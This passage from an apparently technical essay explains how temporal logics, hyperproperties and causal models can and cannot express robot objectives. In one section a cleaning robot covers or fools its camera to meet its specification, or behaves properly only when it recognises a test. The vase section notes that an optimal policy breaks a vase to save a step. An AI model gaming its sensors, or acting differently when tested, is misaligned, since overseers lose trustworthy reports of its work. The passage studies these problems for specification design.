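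A richer label is another solution. If a program computes which states have a way back and labels them *returnable*, the LTL formula □returnable is enough. The program needs information about which transitions are possible. Without it, the robot may have to go through a door to find out whether it opens from the other side.

### A clean floor and a covered camera

Clarkson and Schneider point out that hyperproperties can, by definition, express every yes-or-no requirement on sets of traces. If a hyperproperty cannot express what a designer intends, the intention must depend on something that is not in the traces.

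Suppose a camera sets the label *dirty*, and a cleaning robot must satisfy □¬dirty. The robot can clean the floor or cover the camera, and both produce the same trace. A second sensor could detect a cover, but the robot could still put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. Comparing runs doesn't help if cleaning the floor and blocking the camera's view produce the same set of traces.

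Tests can make the traces differ. Someone can put dirt in view at random times and record each test as a label that the robot can't influence. A working camera then reports the dirt, and a covered one doesn't. A robot that recognises tests and uncovers the camera for them would still pass. A causal model can include the floor itself and require the camera's reading to depend on it, but checking the model takes evidence about the floor from another source. The designer has that evidence in a simulator and can base the reward on the true state of the floor, but in a real building has to rely on sensors again.

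### The same behaviour for different reasons

Suppose two hospital robots enter patients' rooms only with a nurse, one because of a privacy rule and the other because nurses open the doors. Their traces are identical as long as every door is closed. Runs with an open door would distinguish them, so comparing behaviour under varied conditions helps. If the robots behaved identically in every condition, no hyperproperty of their traces could distinguish them.

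Labels for the robots' internal states could reveal a difference even then. The states are easy to label if the policy's memory is a small automaton whose states have known meanings, and hard to label if it is a neural network. A causal model of the policy would let an engineer change an internal signal, such as "door open", and see whether the action changes. This would identify the information the action depends on, but whether the robot therefore has a reason or an intention is a philosophical question.

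Logics of knowledge can express some of these requirements. In these logics, a robot knows a fact if the fact is true in every run that matches its observations so far. Clarkson and colleagues proved that HyperLTL can express a common logic of this kind, while Finkbeiner reports that neither logic can express everything the other can. The results probably differ because the 2014 definition of HyperLTL lets formulas use extra propositions that the system leaves unconstrained. Later work treats HyperLTL with these propositions as a separate, stronger logic. In either version, "knows" means that the observations contain the information, so a robot that drives into an occupied room may know that someone is there without ever having used the information.

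### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a robot brakes and a cart behind it crashes. Whether braking caused the crash depends on what would have happened if the robot had driven on. Let the MDP give a crash probability of ½ for either action. At least two mechanisms fit:

- A hidden coin flip decides whether the cart crashes, whatever the robot does.
- The cart's driver guesses by coin flip whether the robot will brake, and crashes if the guess is wrong.

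With the hidden coin, the crash would have happened anyway, whereas with the guessing driver, driving on would have prevented it. Both mechanisms give the same transition probabilities, so every policy produces the same distribution of traces, and each state has the same possible futures under both. No reward, hyperproperty or branching-time formula over this MDP can distinguish them. More trials don't help, because each run contains only one of the two actions.

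If a label recorded the driver's guess, the designer could compare runs with the same guess and different actions. If the guess is unobservable, the designer needs a causal model of how hidden factors and actions together produce the outcome. A simulator is such a model and can replay a run with the same random numbers and a different action. But another simulator with the same probabilities might use its random numbers differently and lead to the opposite answer. The designer also has to choose the alternative action, because "not braking" could mean driving on or swerving.

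### Side effects that nobody named

Suppose a vase stands on the robot's route and going around it takes one extra step. If the only reward is a discounted reward for the delivery, the optimal policy knocks the vase over to save that step. Adding a *broken vase* label to the specification can protect the vase, but not other fragile objects.

Skalse and Abate suggest that modal terms are a natural way to describe avoiding side effects. A robot could lose reward whenever it makes a previously reachable state unreachable. Breaking a vase does this, so the designer doesn't have to list vases, although the environment's state must record whether the vase is intact. The same penalty would discourage the robot from destroying expired medicine, which is desirable but irreversible. It would not discourage the robot from blocking an emergency exit for an hour, because the robot can move away again.

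Comparing the robot's actual run with one in which it stays at the dock would detect the blocked exit. Predicting the second run requires a causal model, and the comparison counts the delivery itself as a change. The designer still has to decide which changes are harmful and how much each one matters.
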